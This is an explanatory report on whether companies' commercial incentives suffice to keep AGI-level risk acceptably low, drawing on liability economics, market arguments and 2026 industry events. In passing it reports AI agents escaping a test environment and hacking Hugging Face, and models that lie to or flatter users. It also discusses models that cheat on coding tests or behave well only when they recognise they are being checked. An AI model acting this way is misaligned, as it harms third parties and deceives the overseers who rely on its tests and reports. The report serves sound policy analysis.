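# Is ordinary commercial caution enough for AGI-level risk?

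## What is the disagreement about?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have the same everyday reasons to be careful as other companies. An accident can drive away customers and staff, bring lawsuits and frighten investors. Some people expect those pressures to keep even very powerful AI systems safe enough. Others think that AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people could cause harm so large that no company would guard against it out of self-interest alone, and they want its developers to work under far stricter precautions. The dispute affects how governments regulate AI, how much developers spend on safeguards, and how fast they build more capable systems.

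Commercial caution is the care a company takes because accidents would drive away customers, staff or investors, damage its reputation, or lead to lawsuits. Suppose a sandwich shop serves spoiled chicken and twenty customers fall ill. The regulars stay away, a few of the sick sue, and the shop's insurer raises the premium or drops the policy. The cook finds another job to avoid being known for poisoning people, and a cousin who was going to invest in a second branch decides not to. The owner can foresee all this, and so buys a good refrigerator and throws out doubtful meat, though both cost money and nobody is watching.

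A health inspector can close the shop before anybody falls ill, and can hold it to a standard the owner would not have chosen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, likes to joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, repeats the joke and notes that it is less accurate since California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025, though it still holds for federal law. Food is therefore a poor example of commercial caution working alone. The owner's self-interest and the inspector's visits both keep the chicken fresh, and nobody can tell from the shop's clean record how much each contributes.

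How strong commercial caution is also depends on what buyers tolerate. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, said in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (September 2026) that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. If Reese is right, an AI company loses less from a bad failure than an airline does, so it has less reason to prevent one.

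Strict precautions are safeguards well beyond what a company would choose for profit. A government might demand proof that a system is safe before training starts, require approval from an outside body, or limit how fast developers may advance.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but the term has no precise boundary. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, with further levels for how independently they act. A chess program that can beat every human would still score close to zero on breadth. Grades suit the safety dispute better than a single threshold because the danger from a system plausibly grows with its skill, range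 and independence, and none of these has to increase suddenly when someone announces AGI. Frontier developers are the companies building the most capable models of their time.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of the difficulty is in the unchecked case. Training rewards a model for behaviour its developers approve of, and a model that has adopted their aims may be hard to tell apart from one that has only learned what they like to see. The second model might behave worse when it isn't being checked, whereas whether chicken is spoiled doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present.

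A catastrophe, in this debate, is harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, far beyond what any company could pay for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, could take over the entire internet. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue at the time was running at roughly $65 billion a year, according to Kahn. Such an event would cost several times the annual sales of one of the largest developers, but it would not count as a catastrophe in this sense if nobody died and people regained control.

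Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. A customer who eats bad chicken can punish the shop by going elsewhere. If the customer's daughter catches the infection at home, she can't do the same, because she never bought anything there. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, Hugging Face was in the daughter's position. Courts can make the company responsible bear some of these costs, but customers have little reason to do so on their own, since they would be paying for somebody else's safety.

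### Two claims, either of which could be false

Optimists claim that the care developers take for commercial reasons will keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Pessimists claim that this care will be far from enough, and that developers need much stricter precautions.

Both sides make specific claims that could be false. The optimists are wrong if profitable developers, behaving as sensible businesses do, leave large dangers in place because removing them would cost the company more than it saves. The pessimists claim both that commercial caution falls far short and that some available stricter regime would do better. They are wrong if the shortfall is small enough for a modest new rule to fix, or if every stricter regime on offer would make matters worse.

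The word "acceptably" also involves a judgement that no measurement can settle. Two people can agree that a system carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether the optimists are right, because one would take that chance for new medicines and the other would not.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, gave an early and demanding version of the pessimists' case. In 2017 it listed what it would ask of any project building AGI: tight operational security, secrecy about research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, and a high priority on alignment work. The project would also need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety. The discussion beneath *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky 2022) reproduces the list and MIRI's verdict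 at the time that no existing project met all of it. Customers might well pay for the security, but they seem unlikely to pay for much of the rest.

### Three meanings of "alignment by default"

People on the optimistic side often say that alignment will happen "by default", and they mean at least three different things by it.

The strongest version holds that the ordinary techniques for training and deploying AI, such as labelling data as well as one can and using earlier models to help, already produce aligned systems without any special effort. The blogger agarriga defends a view of this kind, though without full conviction, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, arguing that present models turn out to be "really nice and somewhat naive". Decker goes further in *AI Alignment is the Default*, arguing that capability and alignment are not separate problems because the methods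 that make a model more capable are the same ones that align it.

A weaker version of the view holds that ordinary techniques may not be enough, but that companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products will find whatever is, because customers will not buy systems that work against them. *Senses of Alignment By Default* adds that market pressure has to hold only until powerful aligned systems exist that can help contain less aligned ones, an assumption that most statements of the view leave unsaid. The essay is unsigned, and the forum LessWrong rejected it under an automated rule against machine-written text.

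In the weakest version, markets may fall short too, but government will close the gap by using familiar tools (liability law, safety standards, audits) in the usual way, with no need for a new kind of institution or an unprecedented treaty. *Senses of Alignment By Default* also includes existing social norms and employees' ordinary concern about safety in this version.

Whether commercial caution is enough is a question about the market thesis, which overlaps with the other two. If the techniques thesis is true, the market thesis is almost automatically true, since companies will use ordinary techniques anyway. A polite and helpful chatbot is therefore evidence about techniques more than about markets. The market thesis is tested when ordinary techniques fail and a company must decide whether to adopt a slow or expensive remedy. Commercial caution also involves some government, since companies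 fear lawsuits only because courts exist. As a working distinction, this report counts existing liability as part of commercial caution, but not compulsory audits or official approval before release.

Writers easily blur these distinctions. Decker models alignment on aviation safety, where engineers find and fix the causes of crashes one by one, and test for new causes before they lead to a crash. But in Decker's own example, metal fatigue in an engine, the fix is a mandated inspection. Decker's argument is for learning from experience, and it leaves open who has to make a reluctant firm apply what has been learned.

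*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a purer market argument: companies usually cater to their customers, and lose out to competitors when they don't, so market forces and regulation will shape AI systems' values more than developers' personal values will. The argument assumes that the technical problems of alignment have already been solved. It therefore concerns whose wishes AI systems will serve once people can reliably direct them, and gives no reason to think that competition will produce the ability to direct them.

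### Careful, careful enough, and compared with what?

Much of the public argument conflates three questions. One is whether developers are careful at all. The evidence on this is mixed, sometimes for the same company in the same week. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Both claims appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and they are compatible, since a company can work hard on safety while also fighting to keep control of safety decisions.

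Whether developers are careful enough depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on their effort. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling up at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). The second International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries, likewise concluded that existing safety practices could not keep up with the growth in capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Neither judgement establishes how large the shortfall is, or whether a company's commercial interests would lead it to catch up in time.

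People also disagree about whether any alternative would do better. Amodei favours regulation but acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless, and that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Decker worries that if the leading developers, who are at least reasonably concerned with safety, slow down, others will catch up. Readers commenting on Decker's essay replied that *AI 2040*, the plan it criticises, would slow every project at once by international agreement. That answers the objection only if governments can reach such an agreement. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present, in an Associated Press report carried by the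 Los Angeles Times.

These questions are separate, so people can combine their answers in many ways. Someone can believe that developers are sincere and hard-working, that their work is not nearly enough, and that no law a legislature would actually pass would improve on it. Neither evidence of sincerity nor a list of accidents would change that person's mind.

### The middle position

Some people take a position between the optimists and the pessimists, and think commercial caution handles most harms but not the worst. When a model invents court cases or deletes a customer's files, the customer can see the problem, complain and switch to a competitor, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it. *Senses of Alignment By Default* finds the market thesis more plausible for visible harms like these, and less plausible as the risks become catastrophic, spread thinly over many people, or slow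 to appear.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei grants that learning to steer models has some commercial benefit. But he expects the race between companies to make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of systems acting on their own, and he sees legislation as the only solution. Glenn Lockwood, who quotes the passage, agrees that companies have little financial incentive to slow down for safety.

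By June 2026 Amodei had turned this middle position into a proposal for strict precautions against a short list of dangers. Developers of models above a certain threshold of computing power would have to submit them to outside testing for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds. Amodei compares the arrangement to the regulation of aircraft, cars and drugs, but says AI may one day need to be treated more like nuclear materials.

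The weak point of this approach is that somebody has to list the worst harms in advance, separating them from ordinary ones, when the same defect can cause both. A model that cheats on a coding test because cheating scores well may waste an afternoon of its user's time. The same tendency in a far more capable system, with access to more of the world, could do much more harm. An optimist can see this as good news, because the customer's complaint about the lost afternoon gives the developer a reason to find the defect early. A pessimist will reply that the developer may fix only the symptom the customer noticed.

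### Where matters stand in late 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a call from Amodei, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). In theory any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but their proposals depend on acting together and, in part, on regulation.

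The US government has not been receptive. Two days later President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Vice President JD Vance likened the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that the United States opposes any form of "robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) instead quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". That wording would leave room for strict rules at home, though Trump's September statement left very little room for them.

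## Why might market pressure make developers careful enough?

If the US government adds few rules, safety will depend largely on the pressures developers already face. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that the market, liability law and regulation appear to give AI companies less reason to be careful than companies in other industries, and that competition could weaken these incentives further by rewarding speed. An optimist has to show either that the incentives are stronger than the paper suggests or that making developers careful enough is easier than it looks.

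### Unreliable AI does not sell

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a case for safety to readers who mainly wanted to win the race to AGI. He argued that a company gains little from building AGI first if it can't deploy it, and that alignment could well be the obstacle to deployment.

Aschenbrenner reasoned that training a system to produce answers people approve of works only as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a system writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for anybody to follow, the method fails, and the developer can no longer assure customers that the system won't, say, break the law. The developer therefore needs better alignment methods to sell its product, whatever it thinks about catastrophe. Aschenbrenner didn't claim that this was certain, but he thought a solution would be enormously valuable even if poor alignment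 blocked deployment in only half of the plausible futures.

He also expected the public to add to the pressure. In February 2020 society hardly seemed to be paying attention to covid, and a few weeks later the United States went into lockdown. He predicted that journalists, employees and governments would react to AGI just as abruptly and clumsily. He thought the clumsiness might even favour caution, since lockdowns suggest that a frightened society forbids too much. In his view, no board would release a system that many serious experts thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Much of this pressure would come from new regulation, so his argument doesn't rely on commercial caution alone.

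Aschenbrenner made this argument to tell developers that they weren't being careful enough. He thought the field was not on track to align superhuman systems, and that anyone hoping to win should invest far more in alignment. A reason for companies to be careful is weak evidence that they will be, particularly when the person giving it reports that they haven't been. A defender can answer that the incentive grows as deployment gets closer. But then the large investments would come late, which is fine only if alignment turns out to be quick.

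In the best reply, a commenter distinguished a system that does what users want from one that only appears to. Commercial pressure would probably prevent a repeat of early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations. But a company can do that by training away whatever behaviour users noticed. It has much less commercial reason to find out whether a model behaves well only while people are checking. The commenter also feared that fixing the visible problems would lead developers to believe they had solved the others.

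Others in the discussion defended Aschenbrenner, arguing that regulators and outside experts could use tests that are harder to fool than customers are. But one of them doubted that governments would regulate deployment well, and thought they would eventually have to regulate development, which would be much harder.

In 2025 several companies sold models that plainly lied to users, including OpenAI's o3. One participant in an online debate about competing AI projects observed that many customers, the writer included, complained but switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. The writer expected companies to reduce the most noticeable lying within months, and OpenAI had just withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, apparently in response to complaints. On balance, the writer still had somewhat less faith in consumer pressure than before. This is one user's impression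 of a market and deserves little weight, but it illustrates a difference the argument tends to overlook between customers complaining, which gives a company information, and customers leaving, which costs it revenue.

Participants also debated whether buyers would pay for alignment they can't see. An optimist thought this more promising than ethical shopping, because a person who buys from a company with a good environmental record gets nothing personally, whereas a person who buys an aligned AI avoids being cheated by it. The sceptic replied that a seriously misaligned model would probably behave well in everyday use, so the buyer would notice no benefit. The sceptic also guessed that fewer than 500 people could follow the technical argument that one company's systems are aligned and another's are not. The optimist answered that everyone else could rely on experts or a government institute.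 Buyers could do this, as patients already do with medicines. Companies that seek such an endorsement because buyers ask for it are still exercising commercial caution, but a legal requirement to get one would be a stricter standard.

### Training models to obey made them useful

The best evidence that safety and profit can coincide comes from how chatbots became products. Early large language models continued whatever text a person gave them, so they might follow a question with a list of more questions. For InstructGPT, published in 2022, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model to produce the kind of answers they preferred. The raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models also made things up less often and produced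 less abusive text when told to be respectful.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that alignment can do much against misuse, but even they accept that this kind of training was commercially worthwhile. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) credits alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and calls it "instrumental" in bringing language models to market.

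This is the ideal case for a company. The safeguard improved the product enough to more than make up for the extra time, money or lost capability it required, so nobody had to appeal to the developers' consciences.

The overlap between what sells and what is safe has two limits. The first is that customers also value obedience when the request is harmful. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, so it produced worse abuse when researchers asked for abusive text. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with fraud, where a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. Obedience is worth money to the customer in both cases. The second limit, which Aschenbrenner relied on, is that raters could only reward what they recognised as good, so training on their ratings improves safety only as long as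 they are competent to judge.

### Customers and courts matter more than the founder's character

Matthew Barnett argues in a forum post that customers and law will shape AI systems more than developers' personal values will. He thinks there will be no "first AGI" in any meaningful sense. He expects systems to become a little more general each year, under the same pressures that shaped GPT-4. Many pessimists instead believe that market pressure will shape AI products only until one team builds the first general system, and that everything will then depend on that team's intentions. If Barnett is right, people who want good outcomes should worry less about whether a chief executive is virtuous and more about the laws and markets around the company.

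Barnett concedes that AI is cheaper to train and run at enormous scale, so a few firms may dominate, and that governments might even take over development. A firm with few rivals has less to fear from unhappy customers. A commenter went further and suggested that advanced AI could upset the monopoly on force that gives states their power, possibly to the developers' advantage. Neither customers nor courts could discipline a company in that position. Barnett's gradualism doesn't rule this out, since a company could gain that much power gradually.

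For now, existing law does apply to AI companies. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, complains that AI executives talk as if they worked in a legal vacuum. In *Slippery slop*, she points out that they are already subject to product liability for defective goods, the general duty not to act negligently, and consumer protection law. Several judges have let such cases against AI companies go forward at an early stage. This supports Barnett's premise that law constrains developers. But Khan draws the opposite lesson and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies, because Meta's self-governance schemes from about 2018 onwards seemed to her designed mostly to keep the government away.

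### Slow adoption and ordinary control

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against drastic measures. They predict that AI will arrive slowly enough for people to cope with it by familiar means. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and organisations start using the products, and institutions reorganise to use them well. Every stage takes time, and the later ones take longest. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5%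 of working hours.

Adoption slows further where mistakes have serious consequences. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool also relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could flag sepsis that a doctor had already recognized. Experiences like this make hospitals slow to trust the next tool.

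Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies heavily on commercial caution. They argue that a business won't hand an important decision to a system that hasn't managed unimportant ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, which takes the order literally and breaks traffic laws or steals. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They also describe many ways to control a model that don't depend on it having good aims, such as monitoring it, cutting it off automatically when something exceeds a safe limit, and giving it access only to what its task requires.

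They think market forces suffice "in many cases" and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They see races to the bottom as common in industrial history and say regulation has been able to stop them, though they also cite self-driving cars as an industry where the more careful companies have done better. Their view is closest to the weakest version of alignment by default from the previous section, in which government uses its usual tools to deal with the risks that remain.

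They oppose nonproliferation, meaning licences, export controls and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If everyone depends on a handful of models, a flaw in one exposes everybody, and a single leak of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) defeats the policy. They would instead put the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. This would include screening orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, and helping defenders find holes in their own software before cyberattackers do.

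The essay acknowledges that its optimism about accidents could be wrong. Competition might be unusually fierce. A company might be large enough to take civilisation down with it, which would make its bankruptcy "little consolation". Or an obscure business's AI agent might escape and copy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. That uncertainty alone is a poor reason for confidence, and when the possible harm is serious, it is a reason to wait for the research.

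*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) clarifies Narayanan and Kapoor's position by separating their safety case from their economic case. The economic case is that slow adoption will keep AI from transforming the economy overnight. The safety case rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The two claims are independent, and the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the slow effect on jobs while arguing that dangers from cyberattacks and biology justified extraordinary government action. In reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. Narayanan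 and Kapoor add that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is awkward for their position because it recommends resilience instead of restriction.

They have also given more prominence to a possible exception. In 2025 they held that their framework would hold even for self-improving AI, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better design can't remove them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

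*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues against inferring that AI is a normal technology from its gradual effects. The effects may well be gradual at first, but people can infer little from that about what comes afterwards. The essay adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences.

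The bottlenecks may protect people less than they seem to. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says AI will take decades to produce real value in the economy because so many things have to go right first. That is plausible for benefits, but harm often needs only one thing to go wrong. For example, a hospital must retrain its staff and change its records to gain from a diagnostic system, whereas a thief can use a stolen password right away.

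The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to fit into the framework, in which risk comes from deployment. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before any cautious customer was involved. Ramos notes in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that other laboratories had also had unplanned escapes. The attack also counts against the claim that control is not particularly hard, since one of the best-funded developers failed at it. An optimist can fairly say that the failure was survivable and that everyone learned of it.

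### Engineers don't like their machines to blow up

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a simpler argument based on the habits of engineers. He says people develop AI step by step, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology. In support, he cites Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers have no special term for building bridges that don't fall down and just call it building bridges.

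Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued along the same lines. In a 2019 debate with Russell and others, he said that anyone building a superintelligent machine would have to be remarkably stupid to give it open-ended goals without safeguards. In 2024 he compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI to demanding, in 1925, a way to make transoceanic jets safe. Nobody could have done that before the jet engine was invented, and jets later became safe through decades of careful engineering.

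This argument's strength is that it describes how most machines became safe. But it also relies on engineers who would be ashamed of a failure even if the company could afford it, and commercial incentives alone don't produce such engineers. Part of LeCun's case for waiting was that, in 2024, he thought nobody had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. AI has advanced enough since then to make that a much weaker reason.

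Russell rejected Pinker's use of his remark. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he answered that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail and then finding ways to prevent it. That culture is therefore no reason to stop pointing out possible failures. The jet analogy is also limited because engineers learned much of what they know about jets by studying crashes, whereas an AGI disaster might leave no one alive to study it.

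### Getting through without heroic care

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asks the least of developers. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he supposes that the research communities worried about AI takeover stop growing and make no surprising discoveries. He thought people would still have a more than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover. "Dignity" was a half-joking word in those communities for how seriously humanity was trying.

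He divided the problem into two parts, the first of which is building safe AI at roughly human level. He thought danger was likely by default at this stage, but that the problem might turn out to be easy. Much depends on whether people reward a model accurately for good behaviour or accidentally reward it for deceiving them. Companies have their own reasons to get this right, even if nobody worries about extinction. They might test their models very hard for bad behaviour simply to avoid lawsuits, and might use other AI systems to watch for danger.

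The next problem is preventing dangerous systems from being built elsewhere or later. Karnofsky hoped that safe systems would by then greatly outnumber unsafe ones. The safe systems could do alignment research, repair security holes, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments would impose and enforce standards. He observed that most successful human efforts look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, and imperfect measures can still prevent some harm.

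Karnofsky considered three main objections: that AI might quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, that human-level ability might bring ambitious unwanted goals with it, and that a few unsafe systems might do irreparable damage even when safe ones outnumber them. He judged each less than 50% likely, but at least one could easily still be true. If each had a 40% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all three were false would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The real objections are surely related, which would change that figure, and one of them being true need not mean disaster.

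Some of the conditions Karnofsky thought favourable have also changed. In 2023 developers trained models mostly by having them predict text, followed by a little reinforcement learning. He liked this because it gave a model few chances to benefit from fooling its supervisors, and he guessed that the situation would get worse. Developers have since come to rely much more on rewarding models for the outcome of long tasks, the kind of training he worried about.

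Karnofsky's estimate of a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover is an argument against despair, and he says plainly that he isn't telling anyone to relax. The estimate doesn't show that the risk is acceptably low, which an optimist about commercial caution needs it to be. Someone could agree with all of *Success without dignity* and still support the strictest precautions available.

### What has to be true

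These arguments all depend on the same four conditions: failures become visible before they are fatal, buyers can detect them, the harm falls largely on the buyers, and there is time to correct the failures. The chatbot that invents court cases meets all four, and its developer has months to improve the next version.

Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot illustrates why market protection depends on dangerous systems failing early. The robot misbehaves on a trivial errand, so its owners never give it more important work. A system that behaved well on errands because it recognised them as tests would pass, and the small trials meant to protect people would instead increase their trust in it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but market pressure would then protect people only if that detection worked.

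Buyers don't have to detect safety problems themselves if someone they trust can do it for them. But they can't reward one product for being safer than another if nobody has managed to measure the difference. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether safety problems are legible, meaning that customers, executives or officials can see and understand them before they do great harm.

Market pressure can fail when a product harms people other than its customers, even if everyone sees the harm. At the end of 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The people in the pictures were harmed, while some paying customers got what they wanted. xAI first answered the press with an automated insult, then restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. A catastrophe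 would hurt customers and shareholders too, but they would bear only a small part of the total damage.

The optimists are most guarded about whether developers will have enough time to fix problems. Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, and Karnofsky allowed that only months might separate human-level AI from something far more capable. Months might be enough to fix a chatbot, but they are not much time to discover that an alignment method has failed, agree on the cause and invent another.

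Ordinary policy can help meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Trusted testers can judge a product on the buyer's behalf, and courts can make companies pay for harm to third parties. It is much harder to ensure by law that a dangerous system fails early and harmlessly, and a government that wants more time has to slow some developers down.

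## How much safety does a company's own possible loss pay for?

A short calculation gives the most a company would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. That amount depends heavily on whether the worst accident would cost more than the company is worth.

### The most a company will pay

Suppose the owner of the sandwich shop is considering a better refrigerator. It would cut the yearly chance of a serious outbreak of food poisoning from 10% to 2%, and an outbreak would cost the owner $50,000. The owner would lose an average of $5,000 a year without the refrigerator and $1,000 with it, so the refrigerator is worth up to $4,000 a year to the owner, who will buy it if it costs $3,000 a year and refuse it if it costs $6,000. If the owner's $50,000 loss were the only harm from an outbreak, refusing would be right, because the owner would be spending $6,000 to prevent $4,000 of damage.

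Now suppose an outbreak would leave several customers with lasting illnesses and do $1 million of harm, while the shop, including everything it might earn in future, is worth $50,000. A court can order the shop to pay the full million, but the victims will collect at most $50,000. The refrigerator now prevents $80,000 of harm a year on average. But it is still worth only $4,000 to the owner, who won't pay $6,000 for it.

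In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives a general model of someone who spends x on care and causes harm h with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. If the person has assets worth y, their own cost is only x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of the assets and the harm. The model is about individuals, but Shavell expected many of its results to hold for firms.

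A company deciding on a single safeguard can use the same formula. Say the safeguard costs c and lowers the probability of disaster from p₀ to p₁. With it, the company expects to pay c + p₁ × min(y, h), and without it p₀ × min(y, h). It therefore buys the safeguard only if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(y, h).

Society gains from the safeguard whenever c < (p₀ − p₁) × h. The two conditions are the same as long as the company is worth more than the harm. The value of y should include the company's expected future profits, because the company would lose those too if it failed. The market value of its shares is a reasonable measure of y.

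In an invented example, a disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, the company developing the AI is worth $1.75 trillion, and a safeguard would cut the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth $500 billion to society (0.5% of $100 trillion) but only $8.75 billion to the company (0.5% of $1.75 trillion). If it costs $50 billion, society would gain ten times the cost, but the company wouldn't buy it.

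The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the size of the disaster.

| Harm from the disaster | Safeguard's value to society | Safeguard's value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $8.75 billion |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | $8.75 billion |

Once the harm exceeds the company's worth, making the disaster ten times worse doesn't increase what the company will spend on safety. People can therefore accept the argument without agreeing on the dollar cost of a catastrophe, because any figure far above $1.75 trillion gives the same result.

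A company can pay for a lot of safety with $8.75 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports an estimate of just over $5 billion for OpenAI's whole research budget in 2024. If the safeguards that matter cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will pay for them all, and the gap between its interest and society's will do no harm. The gap matters for expensive measures, and the most expensive is probably delay. $8.75 billion is about seven weeks of revenue at the rate of sales Anthropic had reached by September 2026.

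The condition also assumes that a court is certain to hold the company responsible. If the chance is one in two, the expected loss from lawsuits is halved. Governments can weaken the incentive further by rescuing a company they consider essential or by paying for the emergency response themselves. But the formula understates what a safeguard is worth to the company if it also improves the product, as training chatbots to follow instructions did.

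### When the harm is more than anyone can pay

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such parties take too little care. Somebody with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because they would lose the same amount in either. Judgment-proof parties may also take up activities they should have left alone, since they compare the profit with only part of the risk. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

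The problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay, however careful they were, while a negligence rule makes them pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Taking enough care therefore removes their liability altogether, and Shavell found that this stronger incentive can produce the right level of care even from people who couldn't pay for all the harm. But a court has to know what the right level is. Trout notes that in practice courts tend to compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. A developer could then meet the standard by being as careful as its rivals, even if none of them was careful enough.

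Trout reviews studies of environmental damage and finds strong evidence that companies take less care to prevent pollution when they can't pay for the harm. But he concluded, to his surprise and contrary to his own earlier work, that being unable to pay damages, or "judgment-proof", is probably not what most distorts the largest frontier AI developers' decisions. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could all pay a liability of $20 billion, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Smaller companies such as Mistral probably could not, and Trout had doubts about Anthropic and OpenAI based on their valuations in early 2025. Those doubts are out of date for at least Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

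Trout's finding and the worked example are compatible because they concern disasters of different sizes. A company worth $1.75 trillion has a strong financial reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, but if the harm is $100 trillion, it is judgment-proof like the sandwich shop, because its entire value would cover less than 2% of the damage.

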